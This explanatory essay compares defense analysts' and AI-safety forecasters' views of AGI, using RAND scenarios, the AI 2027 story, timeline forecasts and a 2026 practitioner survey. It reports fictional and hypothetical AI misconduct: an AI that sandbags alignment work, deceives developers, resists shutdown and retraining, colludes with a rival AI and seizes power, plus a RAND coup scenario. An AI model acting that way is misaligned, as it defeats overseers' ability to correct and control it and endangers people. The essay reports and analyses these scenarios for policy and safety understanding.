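# Why defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters imagine AGI differently

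## The two communities and how each pictures AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that works at about human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Two somewhat separate groups study how its arrival would affect the world. Defense analysts assess threats and strategy for governments. AI-safety forecasters predict the course of advanced AI, mainly because they worry that it may escape human control. Both groups take AGI seriously and write about a race for it between the United States and China, but they tend to differ over who the important actors will be, what could go wrong and how things might end.

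Defense analysts work in ministries, intelligence agencies, war colleges, security think tanks and university departments of security studies. RAND, a California nonprofit that houses a federally funded defense research center, is a prominent example. Analysts produce research reports, wargames and commissioned essays. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, collects papers on how the AGI race could destabilize relations between states and how it compares with the nuclear revolution. *AI National Security Scenarios* (2025), which came out of a workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, advises governments to prepare for a range of futures, including AGI within five years. The dangers it lists include attacks by rogue actors and the decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly.

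The forecasters work mostly at nonprofits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded one of these, the AI Futures Project. Another, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long studied how people could keep a very capable AI under control. Forecasters publish dated scenarios, estimates of when AI will reach particular milestones and, increasingly, policy proposals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

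Two publications from 2025 illustrate the two communities. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, is a RAND report. Barry Pavel has worked in national security for more than three decades and directs RAND's National Security Research Division. His co-authors' interests include Chinese military doctrine, export controls and supply chains, though one of them works on risk assessment for AI systems. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, comes from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo wrote it with a forecaster who had done technical research on AI robustness, a former MIRI safety researcher, a Harvard computer science student and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

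### What the words mean

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, though they say they are more interested in the effects of very capable AI than in the exact threshold. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's introduction to RAND's work on the subject, uses the term more loosely, for cognition at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks.

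The two publications define superintelligence in nearly the same way. In the RAND paper, Pavel and colleagues describe machines that far outperform humans in every field, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The definitions therefore explain little of the difference between the groups, and timing explains more. In *AI 2027*, a company announces AGI in July 2027, and superintelligence exists by December in the faster of the story's two endings, so the AGI stage lasts about five months. Pavel and colleagues treat superintelligence as a possible further disruption and build most of their scenarios around AGI.

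On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the federal agencies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that some agencies still use both terms. Giella also reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, however limited, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

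### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They looked for the most consequential futures, whether or not they were the most likely, and they warn readers not to treat any of the eight scenarios as a prediction.

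The set is organized by how centralized AGI development is, meaning whether a single actor leads or several race closely, and by which states gain power as a result.

| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI disempowers both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
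| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Cold War 2", the United States and China both reach AGI, at roughly the same level, even though each tries to deny the other what it needs to get there. This counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The two governments compete to lock other countries into their own AGI products and fill the waters around Taiwan and the South China Sea with autonomous ships, aircraft and submarines, and neither feels able to stop. The scenario depends on AGI staying expensive, since many more players would enter if it were cheap. Safety also suffers because the rivalry leaves little room to coordinate on it. The authors suggest more transparency about AGI programs and unofficial talks between nongovernmental experts (Track Two diplomacy).

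"The New '90s" takes its name from the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no rival of its own size. In it, AI favors attackers. For example, it is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of development, in close partnership with American companies, and everyone else trails by more than a year. The United States gains growth and military strength, and Washington decides who else may use the technology. All this assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. The authors state this assumption openly and return to it elsewhere.

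"The Corked Bottle" starts with an accident, such as a large AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centers to international monitoring, somewhat as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear programs. The United States and China both sign the treaty but cheat. Inspectors cannot verify compliance well, so each side watches the other for signs of cheating, such as a sudden run of scientific breakthroughs. The authors describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country would do better if both held back, but neither can trust the other to do so. Although a machine failure starts the scenario, the danger that remains at the end is a familiar one between states.

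In most of the eight scenarios, AGI is an instrument. States and companies build it, withhold it or lose control over who has it. The main actors are the United States and China, followed by their allies and large firms. Corporations, criminals and radicals are more prominent in "The Wild Frontier", where anyone can get the technology. The bad outcome is usually an unfavorable shift of power or a war caused by fear of one. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", Chinese leaders conclude that they are about to fall behind permanently, so they escalate, perhaps over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's reasoning before Pearl Harbor.

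"The AGI Coup" is the clear exception. In this scenario, companies rush to deploy AGI systems without adequate safeguards. The systems coordinate with one another, pursue their own goals and become too essential for anyone to switch off, and a coalition under AGI control becomes the dominant geopolitical actor. The paper does not try to explain how such a coup would unfold, and it refers readers to *AI 2027* for a fuller account of how AI systems might collude. Although most of humanity loses control of its future, the paper puts the scenario in the same category as "The Wild Frontier", in which AGI "disempowers the United States and its adversaries". The outcome scale measures the power of states, so a takeover by machines appears on it as a loss shared by all states.

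The report is written for American policymakers and asks them to think more broadly and begin preparing now. It makes no specific recommendations for individual scenarios, but its conclusion identifies a few measures that would help in several of them: maintaining the US lead in research and talent, building alliances around shared rules for AGI, and developing robust safety and alignment protocols.

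### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a story told mostly month by month, with two endings. They call it their best guess about what superhuman AI might look like and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for one key milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers.

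A defense analyst would recognize the human actors. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, follows some months behind. The US President and the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party oversee them. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalize its AI research. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

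In a second plot, OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent. By June 2027, with Agent-3, the company makes about a year of such progress every month. Agent-4 arrives in September. Its 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human, think at about 50 times human speed, and a year of progress now takes a week. OpenBrain's staff can barely follow what their company is doing.

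Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers specified. AI 2027 explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Training mostly rewards the model for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. The model therefore acquires whatever goals lead to the highest scores. For Agent-4 these amount to doing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for what humans want. It follows most instructions because open disobedience would lead its developers to retrain it. Meanwhile, it holds back on the alignment research most likely to expose it and plans to build a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

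OpenBrain's safety team becomes suspicious. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its work on some alignment tasks improves, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes also suggest that the model's internal activity often relates to deception and takeover. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. The story divides when a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

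In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 makes itself useful to everyone and gathers power so carefully that its few critics look like cranks. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the US in Beijing. After a vast arms buildup, the two misaligned sides strike a bargain with each other, and in 2029 the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, believing it will serve the people of both countries. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

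In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Outside researchers join the alignment team, question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the model down and trains Safer-1, which is less capable but reasons in English that people can read. To protect the American lead, the President then has five trailing US companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing capacity from 20 to 50 percent. Humans remain in charge, but a small group of executives and officials holds enormous power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, sums up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

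In *AI 2027*, AI is an actor that has aims, keeps secrets and negotiates, and by the end of the race branch human decisions no longer matter. Rivalry between states is important to the plot because it explains why worried people keep going, but the final failure is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot restore it. Both publications include a US–Chinese agreement on AI that fails. In "The Corked Bottle" it fails because the two governments cheat each other, whereas in *AI 2027* both governments go through with the deal and it fails because their AI systems have cheated them.

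Kokotajlo and colleagues ask comparatively little of the reader. They invite people to dispute the scenario and to write better ones, for which they planned prizes. They stress that neither branch is a recommendation, though they consider slowing down the better choice. Their recommendations came in 2026 with a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing the same interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as proposing, rather than predicting, about a decade of slower and more transparent development. The plan centers on a verified agreement between the United States and China, a subject that brings the forecasters into a field where arms-control specialists have worked for decades.

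### Where the groups overlap

The two communities overlap. RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, well before *AI 2027* appeared. According to Mitre and Predd, the initiative brings together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional experts to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They take no position on whether or when that will happen, but they accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a technically credible possibility. RAND now houses the work permanently in its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which also runs crisis exercises for officials and industry leaders.

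Some RAND papers could have come from the AI-safety forecasters. A month before the initiative began, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, wrote that "the technology itself could become a geopolitical actor", with motives unlike those of governments or companies. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes the race with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and finds that adding risks such as misalignment could give the competitors a reason to cooperate. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humans can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if rival powers are stable enough to let them build the necessary institutions. Their argument connects the forecasters' main worry, the loss of human agency, with the analysts' main subject, rivalry between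 powers.

The forecasters also borrow from defense analysts. Kokotajlo and colleagues used wargames to develop their story, compare the exercise to the US military's gaming of a war over Taiwan, and rate OpenBrain's defenses against theft on RAND's scale of security levels. One of them, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The RAND report shows the AI community's influence too. Pavel and colleagues name Kokotajlo among the thinkers whose detailed scenarios preceded theirs, and acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, whose technical concerns may have shaped the result.

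The two groups therefore differ in their tendencies, and plenty of individuals are exceptions. Defense analysts usually focus on which states gain and lose, and treat a machine takeover as one of several contingencies. Forecasters usually focus on whether humans stay in control, with rivalry between states as the main reason they might not. Two publications can illustrate these tendencies but cannot show how common they are. A 2026 survey of security practitioners gives more direct evidence on that question.

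## How far apart their views are in 2026

Most earlier surveys on the future of AI went to AI researchers or technology leaders. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, put similar questions to people who work on national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 current and former officials, military officers, academics and technical specialists. IST sent 350 invitations and collected responses from April 30 to July 15. Sixteen people answered in interviews and the rest filled in an online questionnaire.

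Eighty-seven percent of the respondents had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47 percent had worked at the Department of Defense, 36 percent at the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. The respondents are a broader group than the defense analysts who write scenarios at RAND, since they include diplomats, cybersecurity specialists and many people who work mainly on technology policy. Their answers are still the best numerical evidence on how people in the American security establishment think about AGI.

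### What the practitioners answered

IST defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and an "ASI-like" system (for artificial superintelligence) as one that significantly surpasses humans in all of them. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of each arriving. The median 50 percent date for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people answered that it would never happen. If the 2038 figure covers only people who named a year, counting those twenty as later than everyone else would make the median later. Seventeen people gave their three dates in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent year before the 50 percent year, so IST kept only their central estimates.

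The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent and clustered toward the two ends, so the median is a poor guide to any one respondent's view. In IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that this will happen, which a median of 33 percent does not support.

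The wording of this question covers any AI agent outside human control, whether it breaks out of a test environment for a weekend or takes power for good. Respondents may have had either in mind, so the 33 percent does not specifically measure permanent loss of control. In July and August 2026, just after the survey closed, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of the milder kind.

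Respondents were much less pessimistic about mass death. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, typically between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next 50 years below 1 percent.

The result that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) promoted most compares each person's estimate of the catastrophe risk with the highest risk that person thinks society should accept in return for the benefits of AI leadership. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), IST's press release for the survey, opens with the finding that a majority of national security experts see the risk as at or above their tolerance. That majority is about 34 people. They make up 61 percent of the 56 who gave a definite answer to both questions, but less than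 a third of the whole sample. Of the 56, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 percent put it in the same range. Many others would not commit to a number, and 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Respondents ranked the top three threats that AI poses to US national security. Seventy-two percent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems tied for third place, at 39 percent, with humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

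### Whether the dates have converged

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group maintains, and a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The Metaculus question is a weak basis for the comparison because it is about a "weakly general" AI system, which is a lower bar than human level in all domains. Metaculus's median date for AGI is more useful. It was February 2033 on September 4, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

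The AI Futures Model forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple way to estimate its date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers at these companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date in the spring of 2028. The full model adds complications, including how much AI speeds up AI research.

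In April 2026, shortly before IST began collecting answers, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By August he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's dates were later, and in the discussion below the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* he called it somewhat concerning that the gap between his forecasts and Kokotajlo's had not shrunk.

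Over the summer, the practitioners expected AGI only a few years later than one of the best-known AI-safety forecasters did. Both expected it much sooner than broader groups of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict and that helped IST with its questionnaire, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median AGI date of 2050 for that panel. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists were also predicting when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after the technology arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a similar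 result from 2,778 published AI researchers, who in late 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

In November 2026 the forecasters updated their forecasts again. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

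| Who gave the estimate | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents | April–July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050 |
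| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |

The gap between the practitioners and the forecasters has probably widened since the summer, though by less than the table suggests. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. IST's respondents gave dates without that assumption, so their answers could allow for regulation, a war over Taiwan or a shortage of chips. An AI can also be superhuman at AI research without being human-level at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes this the center of his objection to the November forecasts. He argues that METR's findings are about the automation of AI research, while people with longer timelines mostly doubt a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything.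 That step may need data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research does not supply.

The practitioners may have shortened their own timelines since July. Shorter forecasts have at least reached their trade press. On November 19, *Defense One* published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), with a headline about experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year.

### What happens after AGI

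The two groups differed on the pace after AGI even when their AGI dates were close. The median practitioner expected superintelligence about five years after AGI. Lifland wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project that its model takes one year to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence with Kokotajlo's settings. It takes 1.75 years if Lifland substitutes his own estimate of how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The Automated Coder comes before AGI, so the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be shorter than these figures.

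Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, uses the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* to explain the intuition behind such short gaps. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the distance from an expert to a top genius is smaller. Chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. If AI also helps to improve AI, the gap shrinks further. Alexander concedes that shortages of computing power or limits in current methods could appear only after AGI and lengthen the gap.

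Some forecasters agree with the practitioners here. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, gives a median of 2039 for superintelligence, assuming that neither governments nor companies slow development. That is one year later than IST's figure.

A difference of a few years matters a great deal for strategy. Over five years, governments could deploy AGI in their armed forces, bargain over access to it and respond to each other's moves, as they do in most of RAND's scenarios. If the gap is only a few months, as in *AI 2027*, there is no time for most of that competition. The twenty respondents who ruled out superintelligence have even more reason to think of AGI as a lasting instrument of state power.

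The groups also seem to disagree about what follows if AI does escape control. A respondent might give a 33 percent chance of AI outside human control within ten years and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050. Even if every such catastrophe came from uncontrolled AI, and none from terrorists or governments misusing it, those answers would imply that an escape from control leads to mass death only about 15 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because people near the median on one question may not be near it on the other. IST also collected the loss-of-control estimates as free numbers and the catastrophe estimates as ranges, and people can answer the two formats differently. But the drop from one in three to a few percent is too large for format alone to explain.

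AI-safety forecasters see the two events as much closer together. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. His estimate is high even within the AI-safety community and covers more than extinction, but it is far outside the range that most of IST's respondents chose. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

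Short timelines alone do not explain concern about catastrophe. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected human-level machines about 15 years later than the practitioners did, yet between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Among the practitioners, 26 percent gave at least that chance to a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people, a far lower bar. The researchers' question had no 2050 deadline, which makes them look somewhat more pessimistic, but the comparison still suggests that the practitioners' lower risk estimates come from something other than their timelines.

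AI experts are also divided among themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they cluster into two camps, one that views AI as a controllable tool and another that views it as an uncontrollable agent. This division resembles the one between most of RAND's scenarios and *AI 2027*. Field defined AGI in yet another way, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

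### Threats and remedies

The ranking of threats, which puts misuse by adversaries far ahead of humans ceding agency, is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. IST asked about threats to US national security, and that wording invites answers about adversaries. An AI-safety forecaster might also put AI-enabled bioweapons in the top three. The option about ceding agency describes a gradual surrender of decisions, which differs from the deliberate deception in *AI 2027*. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which could have favored the earlier ones. No comparable group of forecasters has answered the same question, so the contrast relies on what forecasters publish.

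Respondents' written comments suggest something similar to the ranking, but less clearly. Several described loss of control as a slow erosion of oversight, in which AI quietly removes backups and human skills decline. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are inconsistent about how common such worries were. They write in their summary that most respondents thought the security community neglects misalignment and the erosion of oversight, but in their detailed findings they attribute the hardest safety questions to "a smaller but insistent group."

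The practitioners' top concern about military uses was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can manage, and 62 percent put this in their top three. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to lower the risk. Dangers like these, which interest most defense analysts, do not require an AI to have aims of its own. A state could lose control of a crisis, and even lose a war, because its machines are too fast or too unreliable.

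The practitioners are closer to the forecasters on what kind of AI to build. Given four combinations of autonomy and generality, only 10 percent wanted to prioritize systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, the kind AGI companies are trying to build. On speed versus safety, 38 percent chose "balanced", 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. The group is cautious but isn't calling for a halt, whereas Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

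Practitioners would be hard to persuade to support the agreement that the forecasters prefer. They know a good deal about international coordination and have limited faith in it. Of the measures IST listed for reducing catastrophic AI risk, respondents had the least confidence in that one and the most in testing and evaluating models. Still, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, though some who gave qualified answers doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements.

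### Respondents who reject the question

Several respondents objected to AGI and superintelligence as concepts. One saw no value in either term for making policy, and another thought the military could improve its AI capabilities without deciding whether AGI is likely. Others accused companies of changing the definitions to attract investment. IST calls the objectors a vocal minority but does not say how many there were, and some presumably still gave a date when the questionnaire asked for one.

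Their objection is partly about usefulness. An official who has to buy a targeting system or protect a power grid needs to know how reliable a particular product is, and a forecast of human-level AI in all domains helps little with that. A person can hold this view and still expect very rapid progress. The stronger objection, that AGI will not arrive in any recognizable form or that companies greatly exaggerate what their systems can do, directly conflicts with the forecasters' expectations. The CNAS (2025) commentary, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, says that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but that policymakers should take precautions against the worst cases anyway.

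### Who answered and who did not

IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. More than 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. Fifty-five percent had expertise in technology or technology policy, compared with 35 percent in defense and weapons and 16 percent in intelligence. A larger sample from the same networks would not correct for who is in them, although the report's foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias.

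The survey's funding is another reason for care. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in the project behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario among the topics in October 2025, before IST began writing the questions. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the results do not read like advocacy, since a majority of respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent. The partnership could still have influenced which questions IST asked, which results it promoted and who accepted the invitation.

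These biases mostly skew the results in the same direction. People who specialize in AI policy probably expect AGI sooner, and worry about it more, than colleagues who study submarines or sanctions. The apparent agreement on dates is therefore the least safe finding to extend to defense analysts in general. The low estimates for catastrophe and extinction are safer to extend, because they come from people who have been more exposed to the forecasters' arguments than most.

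The respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security sector underestimates the pace of AI progress and adapts slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote, and others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier. This evidence is secondhand, and specialists in most fields complain that others neglect their subject. Some respondents also thought leaders expect too much of today's systems and underestimate how hard it is to fit them into military equipment. If most respondents are right, many defense analysts disagree with the forecasters about timing as well as consequences. IST's survey doesn't show how many, because it reached few people who do not already work on AI.

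## Four kinds of explanation and how to tell them apart

IST's survey measures part of the gap between defense analysts and AI-safety forecasters, but it gives little indication of what causes it. Four explanations are plausible: training, private information, audiences and career incentives. Any of them could lead the two groups to publish the kinds of documents they do now. One way to tell them apart is to ask how the gap would change if one cause disappeared and the other three remained.

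### What each explanation means

Training can give people different priors, the probabilities they hold before weighing a piece of evidence. It can also teach them to read the same evidence differently. Someone trained in realism, the family of theories in which states compete for security and power, may expect states to compete over AGI too. When a model deceives its testers, a machine-learning researcher may see an early case of a general problem, while a procurement officer may see a defective product. Because people who differ in either way can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, sharing every document would leave most of the gap in place if training is its main cause.

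The private-information explanation is that the two groups have seen different evidence. An intelligence analyst may have read classified reports on Chinese AI programs, and an employee of an AI company may have used a model that the company has not released. If this were the only cause of the disagreement, it would end once everyone shared what they knew. People should also change their minds soon after they gain a security clearance or join an AI company, mostly on questions that the secret information is relevant to.

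People may state the same belief differently depending on their audience. In a mild example, AI Futures Project moved its ideas about sharing out the galaxies from the main text of *AI 2040* to an epilogue and a supplement. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team worried Washington policymakers would find these ideas weird. If members of both groups answered identical questions anonymously, the part of the gap that comes from audiences would disappear without anyone changing their mind.

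Career incentives can change what people in a group believe or who belongs to it. A person whose salary and friendships depend on a view may come to hold it sincerely. If that pressure ended, their view would probably drift back. There can also be a selection effect, in which a field attracts people who already hold a view and loses those who don't. In that case, ending the incentive would change nobody's mind, and the groups would become more alike only as different people joined, which could take years.

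Records of what people believed when they entered each field would help tell these explanations apart. If recruits to the two fields already differ on their first day, selection is part of the cause. If they grow apart over time, the cause could be pressure or training, and people who change employers are the most informative cases. A way of interpreting evidence learned in training should survive the move, but a belief that depended on the old employer's approval should fade.

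### How evidence can widen a gap

Bayes' rule describes how a person should revise a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

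Suppose Ruth, a defense analyst, sees a 5 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI this century, and Omar, an AI-safety forecaster, sees a 50 percent chance. Both read about a test in which a model hid its aims from its developers, and both judge that result four times as likely if people will lose control as if they won't. Ruth's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 percent. Omar's rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. The gap has grown from 45 percentage points to 63, even though they saw the same evidence, agreed on its strength and reasoned correctly.

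Enough evidence would eventually bring their probabilities close together. Likelihood ratios multiply when the evidence is independent, so one result with a ratio of 4 and two with a ratio of 5 combine to give 100. Ruth's odds become 100 to 19, or about 84 percent, and Omar's become 100 to 1, or about 99 percent. Omar's odds are 19 times Ruth's at every stage, but the gap in percentage points is largest when the evidence is moderately strong, and a ratio of 4 brings it close to its maximum.

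Now suppose all the evidence is an AI company's statements about its own models. Omar gives them the same likelihood ratios as before. Ruth thinks the company would make these statements whether or not they were true, because they make its products sound powerful. Her likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds don't change.

| Evidence | Ruth | Omar | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 50% | 45 |
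| Ratio of 4, and both accept it | 17% | 80% | 63 |
| Combined ratio of 100, and both accept it | 84% | 99% | 15 |
| Ratio of 4 for Omar, worthless to Ruth | 5% | 80% | 75 |
| Combined ratio of 100 for Omar, worthless to Ruth | 5% | 99% | 94 |

More evidence of this kind only moves their estimates further apart. Starting from the same estimate would not help either, since two people who both began at 50 percent would end at 50 and 99. They now disagree about how often companies say such things when they are false. Some of IST's respondents made a claim of this sort when they accused companies of redefining AGI to attract investment. Evidence can settle that dispute too. If outside testers confirmed what the company said, and Ruth gave their confirmation a ratio of 25, she would move from 5 percent to about 57.

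Differences in private information can also hide differences in priors. Suppose only Ruth has read a secret report with a likelihood ratio of 19, which has moved her to 50 percent, the same as Omar. They would give the same answer in a survey, but if she showed Omar the report, he would move to 95 percent, 45 points above her. The fairly similar AGI dates that IST's respondents and the forecasters gave in the summer of 2026 could hide a similar difference in priors. Nobody can assign each of the four causes a fixed share of the gap, because removing one may expose another.

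### When honest people should agree

According to a well-known argument, disagreements like Ruth and Omar's should not last. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A posterior is the probability a person assigns after weighing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have quite different information.

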